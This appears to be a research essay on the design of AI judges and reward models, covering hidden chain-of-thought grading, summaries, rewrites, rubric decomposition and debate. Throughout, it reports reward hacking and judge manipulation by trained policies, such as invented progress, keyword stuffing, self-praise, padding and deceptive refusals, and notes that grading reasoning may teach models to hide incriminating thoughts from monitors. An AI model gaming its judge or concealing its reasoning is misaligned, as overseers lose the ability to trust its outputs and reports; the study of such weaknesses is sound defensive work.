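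Whether hiding the reasoning is worthwhile depends on the judge. A policy's incentive to succeed comes from the gap between how often the judge accepts successful attempts and how often it accepts failed ones. For o4-mini, hiding the reasoning lowered recall, which narrowed this gap by up to 13 points, while invented progress raised false acceptances, which narrowed it by only about 7.5. Unless hiding the reasoning also reduced o4-mini's false acceptances, it narrowed the gap more than the manipulation did. For GPT-4o, invented progress narrowed the gap by about 27 points, so hiding the reasoning looks worthwhile. These figures probably understate the danger of showing the reasoning, because the rewrites followed five fixed recipes and training could find more effective wording.

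Milder measures had a similar drawback. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the rise in false acceptances from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for a smaller judge, Pixtral-12B. In the researchers' comparison of the measures, strong warnings and removal both lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. They concluded that the judges had mostly become stricter without getting better at telling real progress from fake. Cai and colleagues found that adding explanations had the opposite effect on strictness, making judges more lenient but also no more discerning.

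The web-agent researchers did not train a policy, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found a similar exploit by itself. The optimiser revised a system's instructions to raise its scores from a judge that read the system's stated reasons for its answers. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the instructions to make every explanation open with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose even though the passage added no meaning.

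### Hidden reasoning in training runs

Some developers already hide a policy's reasoning from the judge during training, partly because they want to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

The rule is simple, but developers have broken it by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the models that graded some of OpenAI's recent training runs had access to the policy's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the technical error behind this went unnoticed for a long time,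 and that an earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes. A restriction therefore depends on the software that assembles the judge's input as well as on the designer's rule.

When the rule does hold, the judge cannot detect whether the hidden part gets worse. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages against a judge that compared final responses and never saw the reasoning. The length of the reasoning drifted, so they added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. They then rewarded a target length, but this still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. Their final design penalised only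 reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

Hiding the reasoning also left the final response open to change. Much of the change was real improvement, including gains of 13.2 points on a coding test and 8.8 on a broad test of knowledge. But the model also began to write conversational sentences when a task required a few words copied from a passage, and its scores on such tasks fell by 24 to 38 points. On translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. Raj and colleagues later recovered most of these losses by training the model to imitate an earlier version of itself.

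### Material that the policy did not write

Limiting the judge's access to source material that an output should be consistent with is a different problem, because the policy did not write that material and cannot fill it with flattery or false claims of progress.

Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer. With this 11% of the source, the judge caught 98% as many errors as with the full source. However, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance. When they showed the judge everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

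This does not show that a judge could manage with 11% of an essay or a story. The claims in an answer help locate the relevant parts of the source, but nothing comparable locates the parts of a story that determine whether its ending works, and a sentence that the ending contradicts could be anywhere. Because the policy's claims also determine which source sentences the judge sees, a policy might learn to word a false claim so that the sentence contradicting it is not among the nearest three. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, since they did not train a policy against the selection.

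Showing a judge less can also make it more accurate, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct human-written summary as well as the original article. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. The researchers suggest that the judge treated the human summary as the standard and objected to anything missing from it, although good summaries differ in what they include. On questions with one right answer, a reference answer helped: balanced accuracy was 0.919 when the judge saw it in place of the source material, compared with 0.852 when the judge saw the source material. Comparing an essay with a model essay would probably be more like the summary case.

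An intermediary can be safer when it describes evidence that the policy cannot edit. In a further test from *Gaming the Judge*, a model wrote captions for the agent's screenshots, and GPT-4o read the captions instead of seeing the images. Invented progress in the agent's reasoning raised false acceptances by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 when GPT-4o saw the screenshots. The agent could not change the web pages, so it had no obvious way to manipulate the captions. But GPT-4o still read the agent's reasoning and often accepted it over the evidence.

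### Judging a novel from its summary

For a long story, the text the judge would need to check is the policy's own output. Yang and Jin compared several ways of presenting whole novels to a judge, using 150 of their 600 books as a test set. In the summary method, a model read each book chapter by chapter and compiled a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few excerpts to show the style. The judge scored the book from these alone. In another method, the judge scored each chapter separately and the researchers averaged the scores. In a third, the judge revised its opinion after every chapter. They also had the judge read entire books in one pass, but only books short enough to fit.

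Yang and Jin measured the judge's agreement with readers by Kendall's rank correlation, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the judge and the readers put the books in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, a score of 13.4 means that the judge and the readers agree on which of two books is better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

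| Judge and what it read | Overall score | Plot score | Character score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in one pass (subset) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, opinion revised after each chapter | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, average of chapter scores | 15.2 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o, summary and excerpts | 13.4 | 15.3 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Judge trained on readers' reviews, summary and excerpts | 27.7 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

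GPT-4o's correlations are all low, and the difference between 13.4 for summaries and 15.2 for chapters is too small to mean much. With 150 books, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 5.5.

All of these figures compare the judge's scores with readers' overall ratings, because readers did not rate plot or writing separately. A low figure for writing could therefore mean that the judge cannot recognise good prose or that prose has little effect on readers' ratings. Comparing the two methods partly avoids this problem, since the readers' ratings are the same in both. GPT-4o's scores for plot and characters correlated with those ratings about as well from summaries as from chapters, but the correlation for writing fell from 10.2 with chapters to 4.5 with summaries, as one would expect if a summary preserves events but loses style,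 even with excerpts. Of the other five models tested in both ways, three also did worse on writing from summaries, while two did better.

Reading the whole book in one pass gave the worst overall result. A judge that receives the full text doesn't necessarily use it well, so a summary may lose little accuracy even though it discards most of the information. All the general-purpose models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle whole books better. Chapter scoring splits the judgment into parts, but it also relied on summarising, because the judge received each new chapter with a summary of the earlier ones.

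The trained judge's results suggest that the summaries contained much more useful information than GPT-4o extracted. This eight-billion-parameter model learned from 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. Its overall correlation of 27.7 corresponds to agreement on about 64% of pairs. Some of that agreement may come from the title, genre and premise, which the judges also received. A model that has read thousands of reviews could learn that readers tend to rate certain genres more highly. This would help it predict ratings, but using its scores as a training reward would encourage a policy to choose a popular genre.

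None of the novelists was trying to fool the summariser. Yang and Jin note that an author could submit a plot outline, character designs and writing samples before finishing a book, and receive a score close to the one the finished book would get. This is convenient for an author but a weakness in a training reward. Without deceiving the summariser, a policy could earn most of the reward with a strong outline and a few polished pages while neglecting whatever the summary leaves out.

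Training a summariser with rewards can also distort its summaries. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to summarise information about users from several sources. A second model used the summaries to predict what the users would do. When the reward depended on how much probability the second model gave to the correct prediction, the summaries concentrated on users' past activities and included little from the other sources. The summariser kept the details that changed the prediction most and dropped subtler ones. A summariser trained to help a judge reach confident verdicts might similarly keep a story's dramatic events and drop its quieter connections.

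### Rewriting in a uniform style

Rewriting is meant to preserve an output's content and change only its style. In style normalisation, for example, a model puts every response into the same plain format before the judge reads it. If this works, a policy gains nothing from headings, confident phrasing or scholarly tone. But a faithful rewrite also preserves invented facts and misleading selections of true ones.

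*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation explained the mistakes that judges made when marking mathematics, using 224 answers by high-school students that experts had marked. One of the better judges, Gemini 3 Pro, gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.7% of answers and was wrong by at least two points on 28.7%. By comparison, when a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

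The researchers then took 72 answers on which the judge had been wrong by at least two points and had each one rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge was still wrong by that much on 64 of them (88.9%) and gave exactly the right mark on two. Even this small improvement may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers had selected answers the judge marked badly, and some marks would probably have improved if the judge had marked the originals again.

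The rewrites probably failed because most of the judge's mistakes concerned the mathematics. Mao and colleagues examined 64 badly marked answers and found that the most common problem was undeserved partial credit after an error, followed by leniency about gaps in the logic. A rewrite that preserves the logic also preserves these gaps. However, the students were writing for an exam and had no reason to exploit a language model's formatting biases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that style causes few of a judge's ordinary mistakes on this task, but it provides little evidence about how much deliberate or learned manipulation a rewrite would prevent.

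A rewrite can also change the content. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword responses, keeping as little of the original wording as possible. The researchers checked 40 rewrites by hand, and 39 kept their meaning. The exception came from a prompt with one correct answer, such as a country's name, that could not be worded differently. A second model checked all 400 rewrites and flagged nine (2.25%) as possibly wrong.

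An error rate of 2.25% is low for a fixed set of texts, but training could make such errors more common if they raise the score. With 256 responses per training step, that rate would mean about 5.8 altered responses a step. If a third of them came from one repeatable pattern and earned undeserved rewards, that pattern would be rewarded about 1.9 times a step. This is close to 1.92, the rate below which no pattern took hold in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rewriter would have to be very reliable.

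Some rewriting errors would help the policy without any deception. Reber and colleagues' model corrected typing errors when told to change only the sentiment. Similarly, a model that tidies a confused argument might supply a missing step, and the judge would then reward the policy for the rewriter's work.

With fiction, even a faithful rewrite can discard what the judge should assess. A rewriter might turn the line that reveals the letter without naming it into "He took out the letter." The judge could then easily check that the ending matches the opening, but it could not reward the original line for being better written, because a story that used the plain sentence would look identical. The rewriter also has to infer that the object is a letter, and a policy might learn to write ambiguous lines that the rewriter resolves in the policy's favour.

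### Filters inside the judge

A designer can change how the judge processes the text instead of changing the text itself. *SteerRM* (2026) does this for formatting. It uses pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting, and a tool that breaks the judge's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that respond to formatting. It then suppresses those features during scoring, without retraining the judge. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly targets known biases, including preferences for length, bold type, exclamation marks and many paragraphs. These methods avoid the risk that a rewriter will distort the text, but the designer has to know which bias to suppress.

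The compressing judge built by Miao and colleagues, called InfoRM, is an attempt to avoid having to name the channels. Training chooses the numbers that represent each response to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text of a pair of responses, S is the numbers that represent them, and Y records which response people preferred. The first term measures how much information the numbers contain about the preference. The second measures how much they contain about the text beyond what can be inferred from the preference, and β sets the penalty for it. If the numbers recorded only the preference, the second term would be zero.

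Neither term is easy to compute, so the researchers maximise an approximation. For each response, the judge produces a bell curve for every number, with its own mean and spread, and draws the number from that curve. A second part of the judge turns the numbers into a score. For each pair, the training objective is

log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response) − β × (K₁ + K₂)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer the first response. K₁ and K₂ measure how far the two responses' curves are from a fixed curve centred on zero. A number that follows the fixed curve for every response contains no information about the text and adds nothing to the penalty.

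For example, suppose the fixed curve has a standard deviation of 1, and one of the numbers has a mean of 2 for preferred responses and −2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then K is about 2.3 for each response, or 4.6 for the pair. If including this number raises the predicted probability of the right preference from 0.6 to 0.8, the first part of the objective rises by about 0.29, so the number is worth keeping only if β is below about 0.06. The objective therefore tends to remove weak predictors of preference, whatever feature of the text they represent.

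The filter keeps features that predict people's choices, and those features may not reflect quality. If people tended to choose longer responses, length would help predict their choices, so the filter would tend to keep it. The filter might also drop a feature that matters in only a few texts, such as an early clue that explains an ending, because it adds too little predictive power on average.

Unlike most work on summaries and rewrites, these experiments trained policies against the filter. Miao and colleagues used four models with seven or eight billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the responses. With Llama 2, on one set of helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the one trained with an ordinary judge in 58.5% of comparisons, lost in 13.9% and tied in the rest.

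The filter had mixed results against a simpler defence, which kept the ordinary judge and added a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. With Qwen2.5, on prompts about avoiding harm, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. When the researchers added their penalty on outliers, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Much of the protection in this case came from limiting how unusual the policy's responses could become, rather than from filtering what the judge used.

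GPT-4 also identified the exploitative responses that the researchers used to study the filter. An exploit that deceived GPT-4 could therefore be missed in both the comparison and the search for exploits, as the deceptive refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 might have been.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests an edited judge more directly. It trains pairs of policies with GRPO, one against the original judge and one against the edited version, with the same starting model, prompts, schedule and penalty for moving away from the original policy. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, rates the quality of the responses and checks for padding, unsupported confidence and flattery. Any systematic difference between the two policies should come from the edit. But each run lasts only 80 rounds, and in some other experiments exploitation became obvious only after several hundred steps. A policy that looked sound after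 80 rounds might still learn to get around the edit later.

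## Splitting the judgment into parts

A designer can also divide the judging among several readers without changing the text. Researchers use the word "decomposition" for two ways of doing this. Splitting the text limits what each reader sees to one part of the output, such as a paragraph, and then combines the readers' answers. Splitting the question shows a reader the whole output but asks about only one item on a checklist, or rubric.

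The difference is easy to miss because both designs often end in a sum. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a rubric with M items as

reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) ÷ W

where each s is the marks awarded for one item and W is the total available. Each score can depend on the whole response, so this is not a sum of local scores. An item such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence" can test a relation between distant paragraphs. But flattery anywhere in the response can also influence the judge on every item.

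Adding up scores on many items reduces random error. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different items are independent and equally variable, the variance of the total error equals the variance for a single item divided by an effective number of items. That number is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equally weighted items therefore cut the variance to a tenth, but if one item carries ten marks and the other nine carry one each, the effective number is only about 3.3. Errors that the items share do not average out. If flattery earns an extra tenth of the marks on every item, the total rises by a tenth of the marks however long the rubric is.

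A designer can separate the questions further. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model lists subquestions and answers each in a fresh context, without seeing the other subquestions or the original question. It repeats this with new subquestions until it has enough information to answer the original question. The researchers expected this isolation to reduce biased reasoning. A judge could assess each rubric item in a fresh context too, so that its verdict on one item couldn't affect the next, but it would still read the policy's whole text each time.

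### Local scores cannot express a match

When a designer splits the text, the simplest way to combine the readers' scores is to add them, but the sum can't show whether a story's ending matches its setup. The same is true of any rule under which raising one reader's score never lowers the combined score. Suppose the opening with the letter scores at least as well as the opening with the revolver. Then the letter opening with the revolver ending scores at least as well as the matching revolver story. If the revolver opening scores better, the revolver opening with the letter ending scores at least as well as the matching letter story. Either way, at least one mismatched story ties with or beats a matching one. This rules out averaging the scores, taking the lowest one, and requiring every part to pass.

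Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test that clearly shows this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each into events, and rearranged the events into a misleading account. In one example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence even though every statement is still true by itself.

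A method that checked each fact separately scored a faithful summary above a misleading one 50.45% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. GPT-4o mini, the model that did this checking, reached 64.23% when it scored the whole summary at once. Checking sentence by sentence reached up to 56.63%.

### The cost of checking every relation

One repair is to show each reader two or three parts together. For an essay of 40 paragraphs, the number of readings grows quickly:

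| Each reader sees | Readings | Readings that include a given paragraph | False alarms, if readers wrongly flag 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two paragraphs | 780 | 39 | 7.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 9,880 | 741 | 98.8 |

With 256 responses per training step, checking the pairs alone would take about 200,000 readings. Computing power may become cheap enough for this, but false alarms are a harder problem. If an essay had to pass every pair, and the readers' errors were independent, a faultless essay would pass only about 0.04% of the time. If the judge counted the flags instead, the count for a faultless essay would have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so one real contradiction would be hard to detect. Each paragraph also appears in 39 pairs, which gives the policy 39 chances to mislead a reader with it.

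### Reporting facts instead of scores

A better repair changes what the readers report. Suppose that in paragraph 3 of a story a sister leaves home and promises to return before the harvest, and in paragraph 38 she comes up the lane through snow. Neither reader can score the match between these passages, but each can fill in a form:

- Paragraph 3: promise; who: the sister; what: return; deadline: harvest
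- Paragraph 38: event; who: the sister; what: return; season: winter

A combiner, which may be a program or a judge, reads only the completed forms and finds that she came back late. The same design would catch the argument that changes the meaning of "law", because the two readers would report different meanings for the word.

In general, if reader i turns part xᵢ into a report fᵢ(xᵢ), the judge sees

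r(x) = (f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, fₙ(xₙ))

and may apply any rule to it. Adding up local scores is the special case in which the reports are numbers and the rule is addition. Reports of facts can do much more with very little information. For example, one bit from each reader is enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of ones. And 40 readers can cover 40 paragraphs, with the comparisons left to a combiner that never sees the prose.

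The forms also block some ways of manipulating the judgment. They have no field for praise of the story, and a reader of paragraph 38 who doesn't know about the promise has no reason to prefer "autumn" to "winter". But each question must be one that a reader can answer from a single part. If the form asked whether the sister kept her promise, the policy could write "she had come back, just as she said she would", and the reader couldn't check it.

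Zheng and colleagues tried a version of this repair. Their method separates events from descriptive facts, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the events in the summary with their order in the source:

score = α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are true)

Here α is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the proportion of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose every fact in a summary is true, and ten of them, about 80%, are events. Ten events form 45 pairs. If five pairs are reversed, the order score is 0.89 and the total falls from 1 to 0.91.

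This raised the average from 50.45% to 65.25%, about the same as having GPT-4o mini score the whole summary at once. On the most subtle rearrangements it reached 57.87%, slightly below the best whole-text judge. Recording the order of events therefore recovered what checking the facts separately had lost. Newer models might do much better with both approaches. However, one model extracted the facts from the whole summary, so a policy could still target that model. Nobody trained a policy against the method. The method also depended on a source that gave the true order of events, which an original story doesn't have.

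### What the forms leave out

The designer of the form above had to anticipate that promises and seasons would matter. The form would have no field for the widower's second cup of tea, which gets its meaning from the news of his wife's death. Readers who chose what to report would have no reason to mention the cup, and if they reported everything, they would in effect pass on the whole story. The combiner also has to decide what counts as a fault, because the sister's late return may be the writer's mistake or the subject of the story.

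A second round of questions would help with the cup. After learning of the wife's death, the combiner could ask the reader of the opening how many cups were on the table, and that reader could answer without knowing why it mattered. But the combiner would have to think of the question, and a policy that learns what prompts the combiner's questions could direct them away from weak passages.

Splitting the judgment works less well for tone and pacing. A combiner can estimate pace from the length of each part and the number of events in it, but those figures are little help in judging whether a slow passage builds tension or bores the reader. An entry such as "Tone: bitter" records the feeling but not how well the writing conveys it. Adding a score from 1 to 10 for the quality of the prose would bring back the risk of manipulation, because the prose could sway the score.

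Local triggers can still corrupt a report. If a form includes a free-text field, a reader may copy the policy's words into it and so pass them to the combiner. Fixed menus prevent this, but a phrase could still lead a reader to choose the wrong entry. Readers who report facts are harder to flatter than readers who give scores, but their errors can affect the verdict more. When 40 equally weighted scores are added, one misled reader can change the total by at most a fortieth of the maximum. Under a rule that compares two reports, a single false report can reverse the verdict.

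### Factored cognition and its experiments

Research on dividing judgments this way began before language models were commonly used as judges. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a research programme on solving hard problems through small contributions from people who mostly lack the wider context. In its example, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast assistants, each as capable as that person. If each assistant has 100 more, the person has 10,100 helpers across two levels. The aim was to record how people break up their thinking, train a model to imitate the small steps, and apply the model repeatedly. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for keeping advanced AI aligned with human aims.

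Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could together judge the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some participants judged whether a quotation supported a subclaim, while others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim, much as a combiner judges reported facts. The claim was accepted only if participants approved every step.

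With the best settings, participants accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 55% when participants saw only the claim. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the full review made clear that they were older. Ought describes such cases as ones where a claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the full text. Reviews could run to 5,000 characters, and the correcting details were too spread out for any 200-character quotation to contain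 enough of them. Praise could be spread out too. One reviewer retold a character's run of small humiliations so sympathetically that the whole paragraph amounted to a recommendation, although no single sentence recommended the film.

In another project, people worked on problems in relay, each continuing from where the last had stopped. *Solving math problems by relay*, a report from the project, says that little could be concluded from it about the larger scientific question.

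*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels. A model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Each step usually shortened the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, for context. People compared pairs of summaries, judging each only against the text it directly condensed, so they could work without reading the book. Their choices were used to train a reward model.

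For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. They gave 6 out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 out of 7 to over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. Its whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step because errors accumulated from step to step. They also tended to read like lists of events.

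Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Nothing in that report would show a combiner that it was wrong. Wu and colleagues also mention clues in mysteries, whose importance becomes clear only later, and small signs of growing love or resentment, which are each too minor for a chapter summary but can together convey a main theme of the book. The researchers suggest that a model might learn where to divide a task, which could help with the misread passage, but they doubt that this would solve every problem.

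### What survives in policies trained on rubrics

In most recent training runs, the judge reads the whole text but answers narrow questions about it, so these runs show which manipulations still work when only the question is split. General flattery may be one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted known weaknesses by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a preference for certain words around step 116, for a fixed format around step 301 and for self-praise around step 478.

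Features that had appeared more often in good answers early in training took hold sooner. As good answers become more common, so do the features that accompany them, and the policy finds the bonus for those features earlier. Self-praise took hold late but did lasting damage. In the medical setting, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. The researchers added the bonus themselves, so these runs do not show how strongly an ordinary rubric judge rewards self-praise.

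Other exploits depend on the rubric items, since a narrow question does not ensure a precise answer. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, about 35% of the undeserved credits were for content that the response only implied or left incomplete, such as a claim without the required reason. Another 29% were for related ideas or a general match in topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one.

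Training can still produce padding even when the judge applies the rubric well. In the same runs, the policy trained with the stronger judge in medicine gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 2.91 for conciseness, and graders without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on whether the response was correct or left something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Splitting the text would not help, since a reader who sees only paragraph 12 can't tell that it repeats paragraph 4.

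Fixed templates persist because many rubrics share items such as "well-organized", which one layout can satisfy on every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check the results. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Responses from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every one reached the length limit.

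Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of rubric items at each step, using the same selection for all the answers to a prompt, so that a template earns rewards less reliably. Dropping about half the items raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The policy still got worse after its peak, losing 16.4 points in science instead of 21.5.

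Dropping items at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three items cover almost the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues found that group dropping improved results in both subjects at all three model sizes they tested.

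## Letting an opponent choose what the judge looks at

A judge could read only a few passages of an essay instead of checking every pair of paragraphs. Computer scientists have found that reading a few parts of an object can settle a question about the whole if the object is so redundant that any flaw shows up almost everywhere. Reading a few parts can also be enough if an opponent who has read everything points the judge to the flaw.

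### Sampling to test the whole

Property testing algorithms quickly decide whether an object has some property by reading a small random sample of it. Gishboliner and Shapira (2025) compare this to election polling in *Polynomial Property Testing*. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise for a large country as for a small one, but no poll can predict the winner of an election decided by a single vote.

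Property testers have the same weakness. They only have to distinguish objects that have a property from objects that are far from having it. A string of letters is "far" if changing a set share of its letters, such as 5%, would not be enough to give it the property. *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* (2013) explains that deciding borderline cases typically requires reading all or most of the object.

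*Hardness Amplification via Group Theory* (2024) describes the textbook example, a test of whether a function is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. The tester picks x and y at random and checks the equation. If 10% of pairs break the rule, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, however many pairs there are.

Sampling doesn't help decide whether a string contains an even number of ones. Changing at most one digit makes the number even, so no string is far from having the property. Similarly, in the story about the locked drawer, changing one word would fix the mismatch between the letter in the opening and the revolver in the ending. If the story had 200 sentences, a random sample of ten would include both relevant sentences only about once in 440 attempts.

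### Proofs in a redundant code

A writer can make a small flaw easier to find by rewriting the text in a code that spreads the flaw out. For example, a table for the string 101 could list all eight ways of selecting positions from it, including selecting none, and record whether each selection contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes four of the eight entries, because half of the selections include that digit. Changing a digit in a longer string also changes half the entries, so a single random entry has a 50% chance of revealing that two strings differ, even if only in one digit. Genuine tables are also linear, so the test described above can detect a table that is far from genuine.

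The PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs") extends this idea to any proof that a program could check in a reasonable time by reading all of it. A writer can recode such a proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. According to *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026), the checker uses randomness to choose all the bits before reading any of them, and has only a small probability of accepting a false proof. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, about one of the computer scientists behind these results, compares the recoding to an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can detect damage.

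The theorem needs a full proof that a program can check, so it can't yet be applied to judging narrative arc or helpfulness. Nobody knows of a code that would make a weak ending show up throughout the encoded story. Ordinary prose has some redundancy, but one wrong word can spoil a plot while leaving every other sentence unchanged.

Even with such a code, readers would want the story itself, not the coded version, so the judge would have to check that the two matched. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes proofs for a similar case, where the checker samples both the original input and a coded proof about it. This establishes only that the input is close to a valid one, so the judge could accept a story with the wrong object in its last scene, because so little of it would need to change to make it valid.

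### An opponent who has read everything

In debate, an opponent chooses what the judge looks at, instead of the code. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, a user asks where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind.

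The agents follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration about the two places. If both argue well, the outcome is evidence about all the lines they could have followed. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

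Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge would have to read. To apply their method to the string of 100 digits, one debater writes down, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. If the final entry is wrong, at least one entry does not follow from the previous one, and the opponent names its position. The judge needs seven bits to read the position and three more to check the digit, the previous entry and the disputed entry. Ten bits settle a question that depends on all 100 digits, and about 23 would be enough for a million. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the property has a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open whether the result holds when the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters cannot inspect.

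A critic of a story could do something similar. It would read the whole story, quote the sentence that puts a letter in the drawer and the one in which someone takes out a revolver, and claim that they conflict. A judge that saw only these quotations would assess one pair of passages and would not see the flourish unless someone quoted it. If a scene in the middle showed someone swapping the letter for the revolver, the policy could quote that scene in reply.

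Irving and colleagues suggested this arrangement for answers too long for a judge to read, such as a 100-page report. They stressed that it works only if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal. With text, a program could guarantee this by copying the quoted passages from the original.

Researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels that contained ink. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games, the liar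 had to commit to one digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

In many of the successful lies, the dishonest agent passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The researchers think this happened because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest agent could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. A critic limited to quotations would have the same trouble with omissions, since no passage shows that a story never returns to a promise. If the critic could also make claims, it could say that the promise never comes up again, and if that were false, the policy could refute it with a single quotation.

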